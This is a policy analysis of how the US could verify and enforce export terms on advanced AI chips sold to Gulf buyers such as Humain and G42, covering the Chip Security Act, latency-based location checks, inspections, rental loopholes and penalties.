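Members of Congress want a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips as the options.

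One way to estimate a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Abu Dhabi within ten milliseconds, it can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out China. The reply would not show which building the chip is in or who is using it.

Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether tracking the chips is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster's account is the only evidence of the statement. Nvidia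 would know better than a trade association what its chips can do, and because it has a commercial reason to avoid a new mandate, a private admission is more credible than a private denial would be.

The inspection option is weaker. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill mentions "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits, so a company could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and the long notice before Pentagon compliance visits raises the same problem. The Commerce Department could choose inspections instead of location signals, as Rehman also notes, so a weak version of the mandate could add little to BIS's existing checks.

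By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence act. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip measures for the act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add three chip bills, and that Congress could release the text within days.

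### Comparing chips with weapons

Most of the ways a Gulf buyer could break its terms on chips have a close equivalent in arms sales:

| Weapons | AI chips | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A missile is missing at the yearly count | A chip is missing from a known data centre | Serial numbers |
| The buyer passes a weapon to a militia | The buyer sends chips to China or to an unapproved company | Shipping records, location signals or the chips themselves |
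| The buyer bombs an unlawful target | The operator rents too much computing power to a Chinese company without a licence | Contracts, ownership records and usage logs |

If Humain installed 35,000 GB300s in one data centre, they would fill about 490 of Nvidia's standard cabinets, which hold 72 each. An officer could walk past them all in an afternoon and compare serial numbers with Nvidia's shipping records. This would be much easier than finding the Saudi National Guard's night-vision devices. Chips in use also need a lot of power and cooling, so the owner has little reason to move them.

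Officers could inventory AI chips in the Gulf much as missiles are inventoried, but BIS has published no requirement for a yearly count. Its specialists normally choose individual shipments to check.

If Humain sold ten of the cabinets to a dealer who shipped them to China, the diversion would be close to an unauthorised transfer of weapons, and a count would reveal that the cabinets were missing. The UAE rule also covers transfers within the country. G42 would need a licence to pass chips to an Emirati company that was not on the approved list, much as a Gulf army needs consent to give its vehicles to another force.

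Diverted chips are harder to spot than diverted vehicles. CNN traced American armoured vehicles in Yemen by filming them, but diverted chips can be hidden in an ordinary-looking data centre. The amounts can also be large. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The charges do not involve the Gulf, and BIS's November rule added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but not for any Gulf state.

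**Use.** Suppose all 35,000 chips stay in place, but Humain rents 2,000 of them for three months to a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent. If Humain knows about the parent and has no licence for the rental, it has broken the November rule. An officer who counts the cabinets before and after the rental will get the same number, because a count doesn't show who is using the chips. Missile counts had the same limitation during the air war in Yemen, since they didn't show how the missiles were used.

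To detect the rental, BIS would need to know who owns the customer and how much computing power it used. The November rule requires data centres to investigate their customers' ownership, which should catch a simple subsidiary but may not catch a company that hides its Chinese owner behind nominees. Usage logs can show how many chips a customer had and for how long, and the pattern of work may suggest that it was training a model. The logs may not show what the model is for, so a ban on training models for a particular military purpose would be harder to verify than a limit on renting.

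The law behind the limit is also unsettled. The research institute IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that US export controls do not clearly cover computing power that a customer rents remotely. The bill it analyses would give BIS clear authority, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS issued its November rule under existing law, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers call some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". A data centre facing a penalty could try to challenge the rule on this ground.

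### Suspending supply

BIS can delay or refuse Humain's next licence without finding a violation, just as the State Department can hold an arms sale. It would have to change the list of approved buyers before it could do the same to those in the UAE. That could still be quick, since the July rule took effect the day BIS announced it, with no public comment period. BIS could also let the approval for G42 and Core42 lapse in April 2027 without accusing either company of anything.

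Suspending chip exports would leave the buyer with the chips it already has, which can keep working for years, whereas an air force runs out of bombs. But AI companies want the newest chips because each generation does more work for the same power, so a suspension would hurt a company like G42 more each year. For the same reason, stolen chips lose much of their value within a few years, while the F-15s that Saudi Arabia bought in 1978 remained militarily useful for much longer.

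This leverage works less well against misuse that has already happened. A Chinese company that trained a model on rented chips could copy it in minutes and keep using it after the rental ended. Withholding new chips from the data centre's owner would not get the model back.

BIS can punish the American exporter, which the Pentagon cannot do in a government-to-government sale. Civil and criminal penalties in its cases came to about $324 million in 2025. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for exporting chip-making equipment to a restricted company. The Super Micro defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. The risk of a fine gives Nvidia a reason to find out where its chips go, though a fine would not directly punish a Gulf operator.

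### Whether chips are easier to control

American companies may run many of the data centres, which is the strongest reason to expect better control over chips than over weapons. If Microsoft operates a site in the UAE, its staff can see who is using the machines, and the US government can demand records from the company at home. Washington had no comparable way to obtain Saudi records of airstrikes in Yemen. The requirement that G42 become a US company may be an attempt to gain similar power over an Emirati operator.

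Humain and G42 can also run chips themselves. When they do, BIS depends on their cooperation and on whatever the unpublished conditions allow it to see. There are no public figures for how many of the Gulf's advanced chips are in American-run data centres, so it is hard to say how much this advantage matters. Even with an American operator, BIS would need people with the time and technical skill to read the logs.

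US officials have presented the terms as sufficient. In the July rule, BIS calls the UAE "a regional leader" in controlling sensitive trade and cites its work with Emirati authorities to prevent diversion. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said the 2025 approval reflected the confidence behind the two countries' cooperation (The National, *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2025). Confidence is a reason to grant access, but it doesn't show that anyone has checked compliance. Both governments also had an interest in describing the deal favourably.

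The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that the country with the most computing power will lead in AI, and that exporting chips to data centres in the Gulf can help the United States stay ahead of China. It also recommends a clear roadmap for exports and discusses publicising the security requirements. The case for exporting the chips depends on those requirements, because a Gulf data centre that rents its chips to Chinese companies adds to China's computing power.

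Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about its risks to national security. She objected in part to BIS's promise to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX was the investor in the $2 billion deal that used the Trump family's cryptocurrency, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. This does not show that the investment influenced the rule, but a licence is a weaker safeguard if the agency has promised in advance to review the application favourably.

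The UAE also has other ways to make a suspension difficult for Washington. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) links the looser controls to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran and to new revenue for US technology companies. BIS cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States as background to the rule. An official who wanted to stop chip shipments over an improper rental would have to weigh that rental against the investment and the military partnership.
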